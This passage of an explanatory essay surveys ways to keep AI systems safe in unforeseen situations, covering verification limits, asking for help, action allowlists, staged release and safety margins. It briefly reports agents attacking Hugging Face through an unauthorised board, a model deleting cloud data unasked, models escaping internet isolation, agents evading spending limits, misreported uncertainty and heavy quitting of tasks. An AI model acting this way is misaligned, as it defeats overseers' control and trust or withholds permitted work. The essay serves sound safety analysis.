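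Even a small share of such situations can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the simulation correctly predicts 10 failures per 100,000 familiar uses, but 2% of the new model's uses are tasks that nobody gave the old one. If the new model fails at 1% of those tasks, that adds 20 failures per 100,000 uses, and the total is about three times the forecast. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would withstand a sudden change in what a model can do.

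An agent can also reach new situations through its own actions. Replaying a single step does not show where those actions lead, because the simulation starts from the old model's record and ends after the new model takes one step. The kart that learned only from a human's laps had the same weakness. In early experiments with chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but a conversation with a person is less likely to drift far than a long task the agent carries out alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared an unauthorised message board, which no replay of one agent's next step would have produced.

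OpenAI has partly filled this gap by letting its staff use new models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took some of the simulation's starting points from tasks that employees had given to an unfinished version of the model, so the simulation included situations the new model had helped to create. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored internal use. But this method requires people to use the model before the forecast can be made, and employees' tasks differ from the public's. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use rather than as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

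OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when employees had limited access to it. The existing pre-release evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before it let employees use the model again.

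## Plans that do not need a complete list of situations

Developers may be able to make a new model safe even in situations they cannot forecast. A household fuse cuts the current whenever it gets too high, so the electrician doesn't need a list of the appliances people will plug in. Researchers have proposed several similar protections for AI systems.

### Proof over all inputs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input in a stated range. For a calculator, this includes numbers that nobody has ever typed in. Verification therefore doesn't require anyone to list the situations in advance. Training alone can leave open whether a system has the property on unfamiliar inputs in that range, but the proof settles this because it applies to the policy that training produced.

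Neural networks are much harder to verify than calculators. Many consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any given pattern of on and off units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern leads to an output that breaks a rule such as "never set the speed above 50". But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Although good verification programs rule out many patterns at once, no known method is fast for every network.

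Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network once checks it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one would solve them all, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

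Verification is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. For any formula, one can build a network that takes inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, and outputs 1 if they satisfy the formula and less than 1 if they don't. Checking whether the network can ever output 1 then means checking whether any inputs satisfy the formula, which is an NP-complete problem.

No method can correctly check the behaviour of every program, however long the check runs. If a verifier could tell whether any given program will ever delete a user's files, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. This is because we can take a program that cannot touch the files and add a last line that deletes them, so that the new program deletes the files only if the original one finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell whether every program finishes. Rice's theorem extends the result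 to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment and concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe.

These results rule out a verifier that works for all programs, or one that works quickly for all networks, but developers may still be able to verify a particular system. For example, they can tell without a general verifier that a program with no access to files will never delete any. They can also make a system easier to verify by using a smaller network, limiting how long a program runs, or putting a simple program they can verify between the model and the outside world. Even Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system is verifiable in principle, though the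 check may take impractically long.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Developers could avoid the general case by rejecting any modification that comes without a proof that it preserves the property. According to the preprint, each such restriction sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness.

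It is also hard to specify what to prove about a language model. A requirement such as "the arm never moves faster than one metre per second" is exact, but nobody has a formula for "this advice harms no one", because that depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to extend proof to the consequences of a system's actions. In Großmann's description, it has three parts: a world model that represents how actions change the world, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

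For a cleaning robot, the world model might describe how cleaning fluids affect floors and people, and the specification might require that nobody is poisoned. The verifier would then prove that, under this model, a robot following its policy would poison someone on at most one day in a million. If the model doesn't include dogs, the proof only covers offices without dogs.

Suppose that on one day in 1,000, something happens that the world model leaves out. The robot might do harm on every such day. By the same reasoning as in the bound based on total variation, the guaranteed limit on the daily chance of harm in the real office is then about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and a more careful proof would not lower it.

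The proposal therefore moves the problem of unforeseen situations into the world model. This can still be progress, because a model can contain general laws instead of a list of cases. If the arm cannot push with more than a certain force, that limit applies to a vase, a dog and an object nobody has invented yet. Other harms have no such simple law, and predicting whether a fluid will poison an animal, for example, takes a good deal of biology.

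Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. In one example, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a drug binds to a protein. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, which gives the knowledge a dangerous use that no world model could have included when the work began.

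### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut proposes that an agent should notice when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help. Training does not settle what the robot should do with the vase on the kitchen surface, but under this plan the robot only needs to recognise that the surface looks different from those in training. A person can then tell it what to do.

He considers constant supervision impractical, because there are too many systems for people to watch and people may react too slowly. A second AI system could watch instead, but it can also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. If agents asked for supervision only when they needed it, one person could look after many of them. While an agent waits for help, it should do nothing or follow a simple policy known to be safe.

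Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse this idea mathematically. At each of *T* steps, an agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at all *T* steps. Their measure of regret is the difference between this chance and the mentor's.

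They use the product because small risks add up over many steps. Much of learning theory requires only that the average loss per step goes to zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rarer.

The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks never would. The proof divides the situations into many groups, each with its own right action, so help in one group doesn't show which action is right in the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 30,000 groups and 1,000 requests for help. The agent has to guess in at least 29,000 groups, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of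 avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

The positive result needs further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Another is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, and *L* is a constant. If an action can be safe in one situation and catastrophic in a very similar one, *L* is very large and the guarantee is weak.

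The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which it updates by occasionally asking the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as *T* grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects.

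They go to zero more slowly as *n*, the number of measurements that describe a situation, increases. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and requests grow like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Over a million steps, regret is 1% with 100,000 requests when *n* = 1, and 52% with about 720,000 requests when *n* = 10. A conversation or an office takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem supports the idea in principle but does not guarantee a useful level of safety. Plaut says the later algorithm is not meant for practical use and requires perfect measurement of similarity, which is unrealistic.

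### Language models that may quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler form of caution in language models. Twelve models worked on 144 tasks using simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests were well-meant but left out something important, and the simulation was designed to create conditions in which the models would go wrong. Another language model rated each result from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

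When the instructions merely mentioned that the agent could quit, safety rose by 0.17 on average. A second version required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Safety then rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
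|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The small loss of helpfulness is weak evidence that models can be allowed to quit and still be useful. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they could quit, so their scores could not fall much. The tasks were also designed to be risky, and the experiment did not measure how often the models would quit ordinary ones. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be nearly useless. Plaut, who took part in the study, adds that the improvement may have come from telling the models to be careful rather than from letting them quit.

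More recently, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that most leading agents never ask for missing information and deliver plausible but wrong results. The benchmark scores both whether an agent asks when it should and whether its questions are necessary, so an agent cannot do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved it, and the improvement carried over to other domains.

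Developers also cannot assume that a new model will be as cautious as a related one. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how sure models had to be to decide a case themselves instead of passing it to a person. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and model size did not predict the differences.

### Whether a system can detect unfamiliarity

Asking for help works only if the agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns only from familiar examples but must flag unfamiliar ones.

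*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigates when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar situations. If familiar and unfamiliar situations can overlap, no detector can always succeed, because the same input may come from either. The paper proves that detection can also be impossible without overlap, and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

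A situation's absence from the training examples is not enough to show that it is unfamiliar. Suppose each situation is a single number and the training examples include 0.51 and 0.52, but not 0.515. The number 0.515 might be a familiar situation that happened not to come up, or it might lie in a narrow gap of unfamiliar ones. More examples make the possible gaps narrower but never rule them out.

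Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detecting unfamiliar situations becomes possible if each one is more than some known distance from every familiar situation. The detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar situation, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, one can also say in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work reasonably well because real data has properties of this kind.

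The number of examples can still be very large. Covering a ten-dimensional cube as finely as ten points cover a line takes ten billion examples. The measure of distance between examples must also reflect what matters for safety. Adding a small dog to a photograph of an office may change fewer pixels than turning off the lights, even if the dog matters more for safety.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on the uncertainty or internal activity of a model trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods wrongly equate uncertainty, or distance in the model's internal representation, with unfamiliarity. A program that sorts cats from dogs may be unsure about a blurred photo of a cat, even if it has seen many such photos, and may confidently classify a fox as a dog. Larger models and more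 data did not remove the problem.

Plaut reports a test of detectors in CoinRun, with the coin moved away from its usual place at the right-hand end. The agent could hand over to an expert when it judged the situation unfamiliar. Several established detection methods did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer an agent took, the more likely it was to have handed over. This worked because running to the right-hand wall instead of the coin only wastes time. Plaut warns that the method would not help if the wrong goal were harmful, since the agent might reach it before asking.

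He also concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He wants the training that aligns the agent to also make it cautious, by making it unsure of its own objective so that it has a reason to ask. That may work, but the training has to produce caution that persists in new situations. A model that has learned to comply only when someone is likely to score it could also learn to ask only then.

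### Permitting only approved actions

Developers can avoid some of this dependence on training by restricting what the system can do. One way is to forbid harmful actions and permit the rest, but the AI in Arbital's story evaded each new prohibition with a similar plan. Another is to permit only a list of approved actions. An AI that can only tidy files and tell jokes cannot give people heroin or a newly invented drug.

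Developers can list the actions a system may take instead of the ones it may not. Forgetting a harmless action then only makes the system less useful, whereas forgetting a dangerous action on a list of forbidden ones means the system can take it. Developers can start with a short list of approved actions and extend it later, without having to imagine everything that could go wrong. A separate program can enforce the list, so the restriction does not depend on what the model learned.

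Restricting the system to a list of permitted actions can make it much less useful on long tasks. Suppose the list covers 95% of the steps that people's tasks require, and each task has 20 independent steps. The system can then complete only 36% of the tasks. To complete 90% of them, the list would have to cover about 99.5% of the steps. Broader entries let the system complete more tasks but weaken the protection. For example, replacing the narrow entry "run the test program" with "run any command" would permit nearly everything a computer can do.

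An approved action can also be harmful in the wrong situation. For example, a robot that is allowed to wash dirty objects with soap might harm a dog by washing it. Developers could approve each action only in certain situations. This again requires a list of situations, but if the list omits one, the robot stops instead of doing harm. The robot must still recognise the situation correctly, and it could harm the dog if it mistakes it for a rug.

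Approved actions can also be harmful in combination. Großmann cites research by Glukhov and colleagues in which people could piece together harmful information from answers that were each safe on their own. He also gives the example of a small group of hackers facing an unfamiliar computer system. An AI system might explain the target's design, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each of these actions may be permissible, but together they could make the attack possible.

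Finally, an approved list protects against unforeseen actions only to the extent that the program enforcing it has no unforeseen flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate its models from the internet during the evaluation in July 2026, but the models got around the controls.

### Gradual release with correction

A developer can also discover situations that nobody foresaw by releasing the system to a few people, fixing what goes wrong, and then letting more people use it. For ordinary software faults, this is often cheaper and more effective than trying to imagine every case beforehand.

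A staged release can still allow some failures. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the next stage has 10,000 similar uses, the record is compatible with an average of 30 failures in that stage. The bound falls in proportion to the number of uses without a failure, so the figure is also 30 for any later stage with ten times as many uses as all the earlier ones together. If each stage has only a tenth as many uses as all the earlier ones together, the figure drops to 0.3, but the release takes far longer. Even that is too many if one failure would be a catastrophe.

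The method therefore works only if someone notices each failure soon enough to act and the damage can be repaired, as it can after a wrongly cancelled order but not after a death. Plaut uses the term "irreparable" rather than "irreversible" because some harm that cannot be undone can still be compensated for.

The first condition can fail even when developers keep careful records. Großmann cites a study by Ensign and colleagues of programs that predict where crime will occur. Police go where such a program sends them, and so they observe more crime there. The program learns from these observations and sends still more police. The new data appears to confirm the earlier predictions, so a developer who looks only at the record may see no failure to correct.

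Plaut illustrates the second condition with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that can learn only by trying them finds out which is which when it is too late to change the outcome. Plaut and colleagues point out that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. A surgical robot, for example, cannot safely try every possible movement.

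Close calls may provide some warning. Two cars that miss each other by inches do no damage, but the near miss reveals a danger. Plaut lists learning from close calls as future work, and notes that it is hard to model mathematically because a harmless situation and an irreparable one can be almost identical. Close calls also can't warn of dangers that don't produce them, and a deceptive system that waits until nobody can stop it would try not to produce any.

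The argument about unforeseen situations is most serious where one of these conditions fails. If a chatbot uses its web browser as a calculator, its developer can learn of the fault from users and correct it. But when the first clear sign of a fault would be an irreparable loss, the developer needs some other reason before release to believe that the loss will not occur.

### Safety margins and general principles

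Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail. People use machine learning where they cannot write down all the rules, so on this view building an AI system can never count as safety-critical engineering. One might object that people have always built things for conditions they could not fully foresee.

Engineers can plan for situations they have not listed. Bridge designers estimate the heaviest load and build the bridge to carry considerably more, so they do not need to list every vehicle that will cross it. A lift has a brake that grips the rails if the car falls too fast, whether a cable snapped or the motor failed. Such measures work for unforeseen causes because the damage depends on a known quantity, such as weight or speed, which engineers can measure and limit.

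Some AI risks also depend on a quantity that can be limited. A spending limit of $100 a day on an agent limits the loss even from mistakes that nobody imagined, as long as the agent can lose money only by spending it. Limits on a robot's force or an agent's access to files work the same way. A quantity that limits the harm from advice, persuasion or computer code is much harder to find, because a short output can do more harm than a long one.

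A margin may also fail against a system that searches for ways around it, a problem that bridge designers do not face with heavy lorries. For example, if a limit applies to each purchase, an agent trying to complete its task may split a large purchase into several small ones. A limit on the daily total prevents this only if the agent cannot open a second account.

People also rely on general principles. A driver who sees something strange on the road slows down without knowing what it is. Yao argues that developers cannot teach a machine such principles, because the examples would have to cover every context and nobody can list every context. But networks have learned to add without seeing most pairs of numbers, and alignment training sometimes carries over to situations missing from its data. Yao's argument concerns perfect safety and does not show that a principle must fail outside its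 examples. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a given model has learned the principle its developers intended.

### Alignment as a continuing task

Großmann holds that no one-time check can complete the task of alignment. One reason is that verification has limits. Another is that social norms change, and the use of AI may itself change the values by which people judge it. A system that fits people's values when its developers test it may no longer fit them ten years later, even if its policy stays the same.

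Großmann adds that even if each system behaves well on its own, the results may not be good when they interact. In a study by Shen and colleagues that he cites, groups of models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he discusses showed that the individual models were perfectly aligned beforehand, so they do not test his claim directly.

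He therefore wants developers and institutions to keep monitoring the effects of AI, reconsider which uses to restrict, and prepare to respond quickly. If agents begin to flood a public office with applications, for example, their developers and the office should work out a remedy together. He criticises MIRI's demand to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, because waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people need now.

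The claim about one-time checks is convincing for any system that stays in use while the world changes. Bridges also need regular inspections as they age and traffic grows heavier, but these don't replace the inspection before opening. Continuing work on alignment is likewise compatible with requiring strong evidence before each release.

Großmann's remedy also depends on people being able to respond. A public office can recover from a flood of applications, but his argument that near-perfect alignment may not be enough includes a harder case, in which a system copies itself and a single failure affects many other systems. If such a failure spread faster than people could respond, monitoring would record it, but nobody could correct it in time. MIRI bases its demand on the possibility of extinction, which nobody could correct either, and the fact that alignment may never be finished does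 not rebut that demand.
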